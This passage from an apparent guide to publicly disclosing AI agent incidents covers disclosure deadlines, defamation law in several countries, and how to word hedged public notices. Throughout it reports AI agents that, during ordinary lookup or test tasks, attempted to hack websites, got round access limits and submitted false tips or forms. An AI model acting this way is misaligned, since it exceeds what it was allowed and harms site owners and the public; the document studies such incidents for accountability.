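A report from an outsider could have shortened the first part, but a disclosure deadline could not have done so by much, because it starts only when somebody notices the incident. The last part is easy to defend, since the government needed time to examine its systems and question OpenAI. The 29 days in the middle are much harder to justify. OpenAI may have been checking what its agent had done, but it could have warned the agency first and sent the details later. If it had followed the seven-day rule that Google and Anthropic use for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Australia would have heard by August 19.

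Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police website had less serious effects. Claude sent it on July 18, and Anthropic disclosed it in October, about 12 weeks later. ABC News reported that the model's job had been to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. There was no security hole for the police to patch and no secret method for criminals to copy. Anthropic disclosed the tip together with another case, in which a model had submitted forms on a government website. Looking for related cases is a reasonable cause to delay publication, but not to delay telling the owner of the police site, because a false tip can waste detectives' time or point them to the wrong person. This tip ended up as spam, but Anthropic could not have relied on that.

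### A proposed timetable

When OpenAI released its rules, Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Outsiders don't have one either. The table below is a proposal based on the precedents in this section, and no organisation has adopted it. The seven days come from the rule for flaws under attack, the 30 days from the new limits at Anthropic and Project Zero, and the six working days from OpenAI's target for a simple case. Each period starts when the outsider first writes to the affected party or, if there isn't one, to the developer.

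| Situation | Suggested wait | What the outsider may say publicly at once | What ends the wait early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is continuing | Up to 7 days, or none if only a public notice can reach the people at risk | What is happening, since when, and how to block it | Somebody is in danger, or the activity spreads |
| The event is over, but a site is still exposed | Until the owner fixes it; after 30 days, publish without the technical details | That agents have attacked a site, without naming it or its software | A fix, or signs that attackers have found the hole |
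| The event is over and there is nothing to patch | 2 to 6 working days | That a report is coming, if the affected party agrees | The affected party has checked its records and replied |
| Unknown sites may hold logs that will soon expire | No more than 2 days | The dates, and the names or phrases that owners can search for | Servers are about to delete the logs |
| A model gives dangerous help that others could obtain | 30 days for a general description; the method stays private until it no longer works on any model | Which kind of safeguard failed, if this doesn't hint at the method | Somebody else publishes the failure, or people start using it |
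| The outsider only suspects which company was responsible | 6 working days for the company to answer, before deciding whether to name it | The event, with the model and operator given as unknown | The company confirms its role |

If two rows apply, the outsider can release different parts of the information at different times. For example, if agents are attacking many small libraries through an unpatched security hole, the outsider can immediately tell libraries to take their catalogue search offline, and explain the hole only after a patch exists. In the last row, six working days without an answer from the company don't strengthen the outsider's evidence against it.

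The first message should give the planned publication date, and the outsider should postpone it only for a specific reason and to a specific new date. Project Zero's former 14-day extension is still a good model, because the maker had to commit to a fix in return. The team dropped the extension when it was reporting too many flaws to negotiate over each one, but an outsider with a single incident doesn't have that problem. "Our server company will install the patch on Thursday" is a good reason to postpone, while "we are still investigating" is a weak one without a date. Exceptions should be rare. Project Zero's long-standing policy had allowed extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025. One was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days.

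The best argument for a longer wait is that outsiders know little. Project Zero can demonstrate a flaw before reporting it, but an outsider may have to wait for the only people who can confirm or refute the claim. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of agent runs, so even an honest company may be unable to answer in six working days. A longer wait might turn a vague accusation into an accurate account, or prevent a false alarm. This is a good reason to delay naming a company or making any claim that depends on its records, but a weaker reason to delay telling the public about an event that an independent archive has recorded.

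Those who want shorter periods can point out that waiting helps only if somebody uses the time, and an outsider usually can't see whether anyone does. From outside, OpenAI's 29 days of silence towards Australia would have looked the same as 29 days of careful work. Meanwhile, other sites lose their logs because their owners don't know to check them. This argument is strongest when agents have visited many sites and their operator is unknown. It is much weaker when only one party is affected, the danger is over, and that party has asked for a few more days to check.

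## Defamation and other legal risks

A company that believes a public notice has wrongly blamed it can sue for defamation, which broadly means publishing a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. Outsiders are unusually exposed because they often name a company on circumstantial evidence, and the company that might sue holds the records that would prove them right. The risk depends heavily on how they word the notice and where the company sues, since the law varies between countries and between US states. This section can't replace a lawyer's advice.

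### The United States

An accusation can still be defamatory if it begins with "in my opinion". In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a newspaper argued that a column implying a school wrestling coach had lied under oath was protected as opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies facts that somebody could check, and can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". On matters of public concern, the Constitution protects statements that can't be proved false and exaggerations that no reasonable reader would take literally. "I think OpenAI's agents attacked the archive" could be proved false, and a reasonable reader would take it literally, so neither protection applies.

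Lower courts give more protection to a conclusion when readers can see the facts behind it. In 2021 the news company VICE reported that police were asking ShotSpotter, whose microphones and software detect gunfire, to alter evidence. A VICE editor wrote on Twitter that police had asked the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air", and called one case "Blatant corruption". ShotSpotter sued for about $300 million. The Delaware Superior Court dismissed the claim in *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022). A ShotSpotter engineer had testified that staff reclassified a sound at a customer's instruction, and that this "happens all the time". The tweets linked to the article or to extracts from it and the testimony, so readers could judge the editor's interpretation for themselves.

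Where a link is placed can affect which accusations it protects. ShotSpotter's lawyers cited a California case in which readers could have understood a link as supporting only one of two accusations, and the court refused to let it protect the other. The Supreme Court warned in *Milkovich* that a speaker who states the facts behind an opinion may still imply something false if those facts are wrong or incomplete. An outsider who lists three clues that point to a company but omits a fourth that points elsewhere therefore loses much of the protection that disclosure offers.

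A company suing for defamation normally has to prove that the statement was false. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986) concerned articles that linked a chain of beer shops to organised crime. Pennsylvania law had presumed the articles false unless the newspaper proved them true. The Court instead put the burden of proof on the plaintiff when a news organisation publishes on a matter of public concern, and accepted that some false statements would go unpunished because nobody could disprove them. This helps outsiders a great deal, because a developer that sued over an attribution would have to show that its agents were not responsible, and the defendant could demand the relevant logs.

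The Supreme Court did not decide in *Hepps* or *Milkovich* whether a private figure must also prove falsity when suing a speaker outside the media. A public figure must prove falsity whoever the speaker is. In *Obsidian Finance v. Cox* (2014), a federal appeals court gave a blogger the same protection as a newspaper on the separate question of fault, but other appeals courts don't have to follow that decision.

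Fault is what the speaker did wrong in publishing a false statement. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that extended it, public officials and public figures have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the speaker acted out of spite. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states set a lower standard for private people and companies, usually negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. OpenAI would very probably count as a public figure in a dispute about its agents, but a small company that rents a model might not, and the anonymous owner of a single agent almost certainly wouldn't. Wrongly naming an obscure operator is therefore legally riskier than wrongly naming a famous developer.

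Recklessness means publishing despite serious doubts about the truth, so an outsider's own notes can become evidence. If the outsider recorded an attribution as 60% likely but published it as certain, the company's lawyers will use the difference. The notes support an outsider who published the 60% figure. Disagreement between colleagues can also be evidence. In *US Dominion v. Fox News* (2021), a Delaware judge allowed a voting-machine company's claim to continue partly because Fox had received evidence against the election-fraud story and some of its own reporters had called the story false. Fox later settled for $787.5 million.

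Honest mistakes carry much less legal risk. The ShotSpotter judge wrote, "Sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness", as quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Vice Media Walks Back Claims of ShotSpotter Altering Evidence*. An outsider accused of negligence can't rely on this, because negligence roughly means sloppiness.

Even a weak claim can ruin someone who has to pay lawyers for years. Most US states therefore have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), suits meant to silence critics. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The company that is suing must then show early on that it has a reasonable chance of winning. If it can't, the court dismisses the claim and the company normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

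These laws work less well in federal court, where a company can often sue if the two sides come from different states. In October 2025, a federal appeals court covering California and other western states ruled unanimously that a defendant who loses a California anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*). The defendant may therefore have to pay for the whole case before an appeals court reviews the denial of the motion. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* (2025) concluded that California's own courts now offer "significantly stronger" protection than the federal courts there.

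### England and Wales

English defamation law puts the burden of proving truth on the speaker. An outsider who can't see a company's logs may therefore lose a case in London that they would have won in California.

The Defamation Act 2013 gives some protection before that point. A statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, and for a business this means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must show the statement's actual or likely effect, however bad it sounds. A developer whose customers ignored a false report would struggle to pass this test, while a start-up that lost a large contract the next day might pass it easily.

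If the company passes, the Act offers three main defences. The first is that the statement was substantially true. The second, honest opinion, requires the statement to be recognisable as opinion and to indicate its basis, at least in general terms. The opinion must also be one that an honest person could have held on facts that existed at the time. The third, public interest, requires the speaker to have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, so courts look at how carefully the speaker checked the claim and usually at whether they asked the company for its side.

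The outcome of a defamation case can depend on whether a judge reads a sentence as fact or opinion. In 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments", and the association sued him. A judge took this as a factual claim that the association knew the treatments didn't work, which Singh would have had to prove. In 2010 the Court of Appeal decided that it was opinion, and the association dropped the case, on which Singh had spent two years.

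English courts also distinguish three levels of accusation, known as the *Chase* levels after a 2002 case. A notice can mean that a company is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect it, or only that there are grounds to investigate. The speaker has to prove the meaning an ordinary reader would take from the words. A carefully worded notice may therefore need evidence only of reasonable suspicion, which an outsider is much more likely to have than proof of guilt. Repeating somebody else's accusation counts as making it, so adding "according to a researcher" doesn't by itself lower the level.

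A public-interest defence can also expire. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr said in a 2019 talk that the businessman Arron Banks had lied about his dealings with the Russian government. The trial judge ruled in 2022 that the defence protected her only until April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted that investigators had found no evidence of crimes by Banks. The talk stayed online after that, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal found that its continued publication had seriously harmed Banks's reputation. Cadwalladr had to pay £35,000 in damages and a large share of his legal costs. An outsider whose notice is still online when the company publishes a convincing explanation could lose the defence in the same way.

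England has a law against SLAPPs too, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, but it covers only disclosures about economic crime such as fraud. A report about agents that edited a wiki would hardly ever qualify.

### The European Union

Each EU country has its own defamation law, but all must respect the right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes facts, which a speaker can be asked to prove, from value judgements, which need only a sufficient factual basis. In Germany, people who make a damaging factual claim normally have to prove it. German courts also allow reports of an unproved suspicion if the subject is of public interest, at least a minimum of evidence supports the suspicion, and the report doesn't present it as settled. The reporter must usually have given the accused a chance to comment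 before publication.

EU Directive 2024/1069 protects people who are sued over their part in public debate, but it doesn't change what counts as defamation. Courts must be able to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and if the defendant asks for early dismissal, the claimant has to substantiate the claim. In an abusive case, a court can make the claimant provide security for the defendant's costs, pay those costs and pay a penalty. EU countries must refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU against one of their residents if the suit was abusive or manifestly unfounded.

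The directive's protection applies only to cases with a cross-border element, so a purely German dispute in a German court isn't covered unless German law goes further. Member states had until May 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024, but if a country is late, a defendant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. An outsider therefore needs to check the national law and the date it took effect.

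### One set of facts, worded three ways

The following case is invented. On December 1, a public web archive recorded 300 requests to the catalogue of Millford Library. Ten contained text that could test for a security hole, but the library found no sign of a breach. Of the 300 requests, 270 carried the tag "tarnholt-eval", which resembles the name of the AI developer Tarnholt. According to the library's logs, somebody using an internet address registered to Tarnholt opened the same catalogue page an hour later. A researcher emailed Tarnholt twice and got no answer.

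The researcher could publish a bare accusation:

> Tarnholt hacked Millford Library and covered it up.

They could publish an inference with its basis:

> We think Tarnholt's agents probably sent these 300 requests, because 270 carry the tag "tarnholt-eval" and someone using an address registered to Tarnholt opened the same page an hour later. Anyone could have copied the tag, and a Tarnholt customer could have run the agents. We have not seen Tarnholt's logs, and it has not answered our two emails. The library found no breach.

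Or they could publish only what they observed:

> On December 1, a public archive recorded 300 requests to Millford Library's catalogue. Ten contained text that could test for a security hole. The library found no breach. We do not know who sent the requests.

Suppose Tarnholt's logs later show that a customer was running the agents.

| Wording | United States | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
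| Bare accusation | Tarnholt can prove it false, and the researcher had no evidence of a cover-up, which may look reckless | The researcher can't prove it true; the best hope is that Tarnholt can't show serious financial loss | The researcher has presented a suspicion as settled fact and can't prove it |
| Inference with its basis | Probably protected, because readers can see the true facts behind the mistaken conclusion | Probably defensible as honest opinion or as a publication in the public interest | Probably lawful as a report of a suspicion, since Tarnholt had a chance to comment |
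| Observation only | Very little risk, because the notice is true and names no company | The same | The same |

The accusation would have been partly false even if Tarnholt had run the agents itself. "Hacked" suggests that the agents got in, but they only tried to. This is the easiest kind of mistake to avoid, since the researcher already knew what the library had found.

The second wording still carries some risk. A judge in London might read it as a hedged statement of fact, as the first judge did with Singh's article. It would be much riskier if the researcher had left out the possibility of a customer, or had left out an email from Tarnholt explaining that customers use the tag.

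Adding the tag to the third wording would make the notice more useful but also riskier, because many readers would take the tag as an accusation, and courts consider what a notice implies as well as what it states. If the tag would help other libraries search their logs, the researcher can publish it and explain right beside it that anyone could have used that tag.

Cable and colleagues combined the second and third approaches in their report on Library and Archives Canada. They declined to confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but listed similarities with activity they had attributed to it. The report still invites suspicion of OpenAI, but readers can examine the grounds for it.

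### "The company knew"

"The company knew" and "cover-up" are factual claims about what people knew or intended, even though they sound like criticism. The claim in *Milkovich* that a coach had lied was similar, since lying means saying something one knows to be untrue. The Supreme Court thought a jury could test that claim by comparing the coach's testimony on two occasions. An outsider seldom has comparable evidence of what people at a company knew.

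Anyone who alleges a cover-up is claiming at least that somebody understood what had happened and decided to hide it. The researcher in the Tarnholt case has no evidence of either, but can report the visit from Tarnholt's address and its time without making claims about what the visitor knew.

The same caution applies to the German wiki, DSEWiki, where the evidence is much stronger. Inside sources told Reuters that officials had known for weeks, and Willison noted that OpenAI's denial was "quite narrow" because it addressed only the claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Yet he also wrote that a cover-up made "absolutely no sense" to him. Neither observation settles whether anything was hidden. An outsider could accurately report the visits to the wiki, the date of OpenAI's acknowledgement and its denial without using the word "cover-up".

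Lawyers can make such claims more freely in court. In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and alleged that the company knew its agents were running amok. US law generally protects statements in court filings from defamation claims, and many states also protect fair and accurate reports of them. Without the words "Suit Says", the headline of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* would be the publication's own accusation. Fox claimed the protection for fair reports in the Dominion case, but the judge found that viewers might not have realised it was reporting on legal proceedings.

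### How companies and a city sued their critics

The most relevant older case for security researchers began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, announced that hackers could attack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Its information came from the security company MedSec, which hadn't told St. Jude first and stood to share the profits. St. Jude sued both companies within two weeks for defamation and other wrongs. Researchers at the University of Michigan doubted part of the evidence, because the error messages from a supposed crash also appeared when a device wasn't plugged in properly.

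In January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that St. Jude's home transmitters had security holes, and the company released a fix. A software update for about 465,000 pacemakers followed in August. St. Jude's suit against Muddy Waters never reached trial. Muddy Waters may have been right about the central danger even if it got some details wrong, so suing a critic doesn't show that the warning was false.

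A company may sue the person who publicizes a flaw instead of the one who finds it. In December 2017, a researcher at Google's Project Zero found a flaw in the password manager Keeper. The company fixed it quickly, then sued Dan Goodin, a reporter at Ars Technica, and his publisher over his article about it. Keeper said the article exaggerated how many people were at risk, since the flaw was in a browser extension that users had to install separately. The case ended in 2018 without a ruling on whether the article was false. Outsiders should describe who was exposed as precisely as they describe the flaw.

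Even an accurate observation can lead to a lawsuit if readers may take it as typical. In November 2023, the watchdog group Media Matters published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Advertisers left, and X sued in federal court in Texas. X didn't deny that the pairings had appeared, but argued that Media Matters had produced them by following only extremist accounts and large brands and repeatedly refreshing the page, and that hardly any real users had seen them. In August 2024, the judge refused to dismiss the case.

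An outsider who publishes one striking transcript could face a similar complaint from an AI company. The best protection is to explain how many attempts it took to get the transcript and what the user had asked for, which is easy for an outsider who kept a log of every search, including the failed ones.

X also sued Media Matters for defamation in Ireland. A California judge ordered X to stop that case, but an appeals court cancelled the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it, according to *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025). The case matters for AI incidents because several large AI developers have European offices in Dublin. Ireland's Defamation Act 2009, as originally passed, lets a company sue without showing any financial loss. The US SPEECH Act of 2010 gives American outsiders some protection by stopping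 US courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of US free-speech standards. However, it doesn't protect money they hold abroad or cover the cost of a lawyer in Dublin.

Companies can also sue on grounds other than defamation to try to avoid having to prove that anything was false. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published research on hateful posts, X sued, accusing it of breaking the site's terms by collecting posts automatically. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He wrote that X "wishes to have it both ways" by seeking damages for reputational harm without having to prove defamation, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024). He treated the research as newsgathering protected by California's anti-SLAPP law, according to Courthouse News Service.

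X appealed. MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case against Center for Countering Digital* (2024) summarises a filing in which X called its case a "vanilla breach of contract" claim for economic losses. Appeal judges sounded doubtful at a hearing at the end of September 2026. One questioned whether the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Judges' questions don't always predict the ruling, but X's argument is weak if its losses came from what advertisers read rather than from how CCDH collected the posts.

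Disclosing an incident can also lead to a lawsuit under privacy law, as it did in Columbus, Ohio. After criminals stole the city's data in July 2024, the mayor said the stolen files were unusable. The security researcher Connor Goodwolf showed reporters that they contained readable personal information, including details of crime victims. The city sued him in August, and a judge ordered him the same day to stop downloading and sharing the files. The city dropped the suit later that year after he accepted a lasting ban on spreading the data. By then it was notifying about 500,000 people of the breach. Goodwolf was right that the files were readable, but because he had handled stolen personal data, the city had a legal argument against him that didn't depend on whether he was telling the truth.

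These disputes became well known because somebody sued, so they are weak evidence of how often outsiders face legal action. They do show that a defendant can spend heavily without losing. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees. Even defendants who win early can wait months for a ruling. VICE waited almost nine months for the ShotSpotter ruling. The Guardian waited 13 months, until July 2026, for Delaware Superior Court to dismiss a health insurer's claim in *UnitedHealth Group Incorporated v. Guardian News & Media LLC* (2026).

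Winning in court also doesn't prove that a report was right, and an outsider who wins may still have something to correct. VICE had said that ShotSpotter changed the location of a gunshot in a murder case, and the judge called VICE's statements about that case substantially true. VICE later corrected its account. According to SoundThinking, as ShotSpotter's owner is now called, VICE acknowledged that court records showed the company had always identified the same intersection.

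The most prominent suit to follow the AI incidents of 2026 was against a developer, OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group that sued as arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Such a case can help outsiders because it may make public internal records that would confirm or refute their inferences.

Critics of AI companies can be drawn into litigation even if nobody sues them. In 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a demand for documents from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a non-profit that had supported California's AI safety law. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #15* that the demand was part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief. The demand covered any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and Calvin said none existed. Mowshowitz called this "Paranoid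 Lawfare". OpenAI defended the demand, and courts do let parties seek evidence from people outside a case. An outsider whose report becomes evidence in someone else's lawsuit might also have to deal with such a demand, whether or not it is justified.

### Access, contracts and personal data

The way an outsider gathers evidence can create more legal risk than the notice itself. The main US computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing computers without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited part of the Act to people who enter areas of a computer that are closed to them. A year later, an appeals court ruled in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that collecting data from public pages probably doesn't violate the Act. X nevertheless sued CCDH under it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a digital rights group, responded that X's reading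 of the Act would "Criminalize a Wide Range of Common Behavior Online".

None of this protects somebody who logs in with a passcode that an agent left on a public page, because the account itself isn't public. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and as originally passed it has no defence for well-meaning research.

Terms of service bind people who have accepted them. Someone who uses a chatbot may have agreed not to collect its output automatically or try to bypass its safeguards. The most likely penalty is losing the account, which can also remove access to the conversations that were the evidence. Someone who found traces in a public archive usually hasn't accepted the AI company's terms, though the archive may have its own. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported CCDH in court, argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract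 claims to punish criticism. Breyer's ruling supports that view, but a contract claim for a genuine loss, such as the cost of repairing an overloaded server, would be stronger.

In the EU and Britain, data protection law covers usernames and often internet addresses, because they can identify a person. The exemption for purely personal activities doesn't cover publishing them on an open website. Exceptions for journalism and research differ between countries, and the EU's top court has accepted that people who aren't professional journalists can do journalism. An outsider can avoid most of the difficulty by removing people's names and addresses from the evidence before publishing it.

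### What safe harbours protect

A company that offers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems, usually requires them to stay within the listed systems, avoid other people's data and report privately first. The promise matters to anyone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, since that can break the terms of service and perhaps computer misuse law. Farid Johnson, the Knight Institute's policy director, wrote in support of the 2025 flaw-reporting proposal that independent evaluation of AI "lacks legal protections". She argued that, as a result, many researchers don't report what they find.

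Governments can offer similar protection. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop private companies from suing. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt some of this research.

These protections rarely help an outsider who only publishes an inference, because they cover testing, which doesn't include reading an archive. The outsider may also not know whose agent was involved, and so which company's promise applies. One developer's promise doesn't bind the owner of the affected website, the operator who rented the model or another developer whom the notice wrongly names. Even the right developer has normally promised only not to sue over access, so it can still sue over a false accusation.

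Developers could close part of this gap with a wider promise not to sue over a good-faith incident report if its author showed the evidence, asked the company for comment and agreed to correct mistakes. They would give up little, since such reports are already hard to challenge in US courts, and outsiders in other countries would gain a lot. But the promise would bind only the companies that made it, and a small operator that had lost customers because of a wrong report would have good reason to refuse.

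Without such a promise, an outsider who plans to name a company should have a lawyer read the notice first. Some law schools run free clinics, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation advises security researchers. The most useful questions for the lawyer are where the company could sue, what an ordinary reader would take each sentence to mean, and whether any insurance would pay for a defence. An outsider who can't afford that advice can still publish the observations without naming the company.

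## Writing the public notice

A public notice should separate its observations from its conclusions, so that the observations still stand if the conclusions turn out to be wrong. It should also give readers a way to check both. Many readers will see only the title or somebody else's summary, so those need as much care as the text.

### The parts in order

The notice starts with what its writers observed, including the time in UTC, the place and the numbers. When Cable and colleagues reported 899 requests made to Library and Archives Canada, they added that 13 of them carried attacks. Without the second number, readers might have assumed that all 899 did.

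The notice then gives the inference, with its probability and confidence level, and the rival explanations. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, October 2026), by members of the volunteer group Swarmchasers, handles one rival explanation well. It describes agents on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent that made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, which might have led readers to blame Anthropic. The volunteers looked into which models use that name and concluded that the agents were probably mistaken. They were vaguer about the operator, calling the agents' computing environment "consistent with" the systems of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models, a phrase that needs a probability beside it.

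The writers should then list what they don't know, because this can prompt someone to supply the missing information. After METR's investigators noted in their second report on the Hugging Face hack that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for two more days in August and gave them a fuller set (METR, 2026). Outsiders have less influence than METR, but a website owner who reads that the server logs for June 9 are missing may have them.

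Admitting a gap in the evidence also prevents a common misreading, in which readers take "We found no evidence that agents reached sensitive data" to mean that no agent did. In Asymmetric Security's report *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) explained that some records no longer existed or were out of reach, so public information could not rule out such access.

The authors then list whom they told, on what date, and what each replied. Eicher and colleagues also published the questions they had sent to Tencent, so readers can judge whether the company had a fair chance to answer. The rest of the notice states which data were released and which were withheld, discloses the authors' interests and funding, and gives an address for corrections. The Tencent report has its own email address, which will still work if one of the authors leaves the group.

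The discloser's financial interests matter most when the notice names a company. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of the lab's revenue in 2025 came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it has to disclose any money from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of any of these companies. The policy is right to include competitors, because a lab that gets nearly a third of its revenue from Anthropic's staff has an apparent conflict of interest when it reports on OpenAI.

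Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that AI evaluation groups are as independent as they claim, because the same people and funders recur among them. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. If either group endorsed the other's report, readers would need to know about this connection to judge how much the endorsement added, even though such ties don't make a finding false.

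A lone outsider should mention any job, shares, lawsuit or paid work connected with an AI company. A security company should say that it sells related services, since a widely read investigation may bring it customers.

### What to leave out

Authors have to remove names, usernames and internet addresses that the claim doesn't depend on. They also have to read the agents' requests, which can contain a stranger's email address or access key.

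Readers need to know what kind of attack the agents tried and how often, but usually only the affected party needs the exact text. Transluce allows itself to give a developer more detail than the public, and to withhold some attack texts so that it can later test whether a fix works. Withholding the text achieves little for a textbook probe, like the one Cable and colleagues printed in their account of the Department of Education, but it matters more for an unusual combination of steps that somebody could copy.

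Affected parties who haven't agreed to publicity should normally stay anonymous. Naming a small website can bring reporters and copycats that its owner has no time to deal with. Eicher and colleagues didn't name the company when they mentioned in their introduction that agents had tried to use "one company's key and security code".

Government bodies are a partial exception, because citizens have an interest in knowing about attacks on public systems. Transluce named the Canadian archive after warning the government. An owner may also refuse only because the incident is embarrassing. If visitors to the site need to protect themselves and the owner won't warn them, their safety can outweigh the refusal, though it is preferable to get legal advice before overriding it.

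### An invented notice

In this invented case, two volunteers found traces of an incident in a public web archive.

> **AI agents probably tried and failed to open staff pages at two museums; operator unknown.** On November 12, 2026, between 03:10 and 04:25 UTC, a public web archive recorded 640 requests to the online catalogues of two museums. Most were searches for the weights of Roman coins, but 22 were attempts to open pages reserved for staff. Both museums checked their logs and told us that all 22 failed. AI agents very likely (80–95%) sent the requests, which changed after each refusal in ways a simple script would not manage. We have moderate confidence in this because we have seen the archive's copies but not the museums' logs. A person with a sophisticated scraping tool could have left similar traces. Neither museum had ordered a security test. We do not know which model was involved,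 who ran it or what instructions it had. The archive may have missed requests to other museums. We told both museums on November 30. The Oswin Museum let us name it, and the other did not. On December 1 we asked four AI developers whether the requests were theirs. One said no, and three have not answered. We are publishing the times and search terms of the requests to the Oswin Museum. We are withholding the text of the 22 attempts and all data on the other museum. We are unpaid volunteers, and one of us owns shares in the AI developer Quillane. We welcome corrections at the address below. This is version 1, published on December 4, 2026, and we will list all changes here.

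The title includes the doubt, the failure and the unknown operator, so it stays accurate when copied on its own. It also avoids the misleading word "hacked". The first paragraph contains no inference about the sender. If it turns out that a person sent the requests, the volunteers will have to correct the title and the second paragraph, but the counts will still be correct.

They don't name the four developers, because readers would treat all four as suspects and the three silent companies as the most likely ones. They mention the shares in Quillane even though they have accused nobody, because a later version might accuse one of Quillane's competitors.

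Withholding all the data on the second museum makes the notice harder to check, but search terms alone could identify a museum with a well-known coin collection. Readers can still check the Oswin data, and the volunteers could show the withheld data to an independent reviewer.

The notice also leaves out any motive, since the volunteers haven't seen the agents' reasoning.

### How qualifications get lost

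On September 23, Cable and colleagues published the first Transluce report, about attempts to hack three public data providers. Jeremy Kahn and Nolan covered it in Fortune the next day. They kept some of the researchers' caveats, but attributed two of the attempts to different agents than the report did and misstated how firmly the researchers had blamed OpenAI.

| Point | The researchers' report | Fortune's article |
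|---|---|---|
| Agents behind the attempts on Data USA and the Australian health institute | The DSEWiki agents, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own | The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| Agents behind the attempt on the University of New Mexico | Not linked to a known group | OpenAI's |
| What happened at the three sites | A few attempted hacks, none apparently successful | "Attacks" |
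| Activity in March | Agents getting round access limits to fetch statistics | OpenAI's agents, possibly trying to hack websites |
| Activity in November 2025 | Weaker evidence, perhaps of other agents | Weaker evidence |

The mistake about Hugging Face matters most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on hacking exercises, while the DSEWiki agents were looking up facts. Cable and colleagues stressed that agents with ordinary search tasks had turned to hacking, and Kahn and Nolan repeated the point. But a reader who thinks the same agents attacked Hugging Face can easily explain the hacking as part of their job. Von Arx and her co-authors had already written on collusion.wiki that the wiki agents were probably a separate group.

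OpenAI's agents may well have been behind the New Mexico attempt too. But Kahn and Nolan presented this as Transluce's finding, so the researchers appeared to make an accusation they had avoided making.

The report's wording made these mistakes easier to make. In the opening paragraph, the researchers linked "at least some of this activity" to earlier swarms (groups of agents that coordinate) without naming them. The next sentence listed three earlier incidents, starting with Hugging Face. In the summary, they tied two of the attempts to "a previously reported agent swarm", again without naming DSEWiki. They also called the Australian attempt "part of the first reported instance of agents hacking a government", though they had no evidence that it had worked.

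Other accounts dropped more of the qualifications. On September 25, Aleinikov (2026) wrote in the blog post *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website* that agents had "hacked 3 sites" and that OpenAI and Australia's prime minister had confirmed it. Their confirmation covered only Australian government sites, not Data USA or New Mexico. Smalley mentioned reports that agents had "hacked" the US Department of Education, although that attempt had apparently failed. Ars Technica mistook the wiki agents' lookup tasks for a test of hacking ability, but it kept the qualification that the agents were "self-identifying" as OpenAI's.

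Authors can also drop their own caveats when they summarize a report. Von Arx and her co-authors wrote in their report, "We believe OpenAI discovered the message board". The link's description on social media, which is all many people will read, is "OpenAI noticed and said nothing", without "we believe".

The main doubt therefore belongs in the title, the link description and the first sentence. Transluce states it in the one-line summaries on its investigations page, one of which ends with "no successful bypass established". Fortune referred to OpenAI's agents "hacking websites" in its article's headline, but was more careful in the title for search engines, where it wrote that they "may have attacked" a cryptocurrency exchange.

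In a summary, "some" and "two of the three" force readers to work out which ones. The Transluce summary would have been harder to misread in this form:

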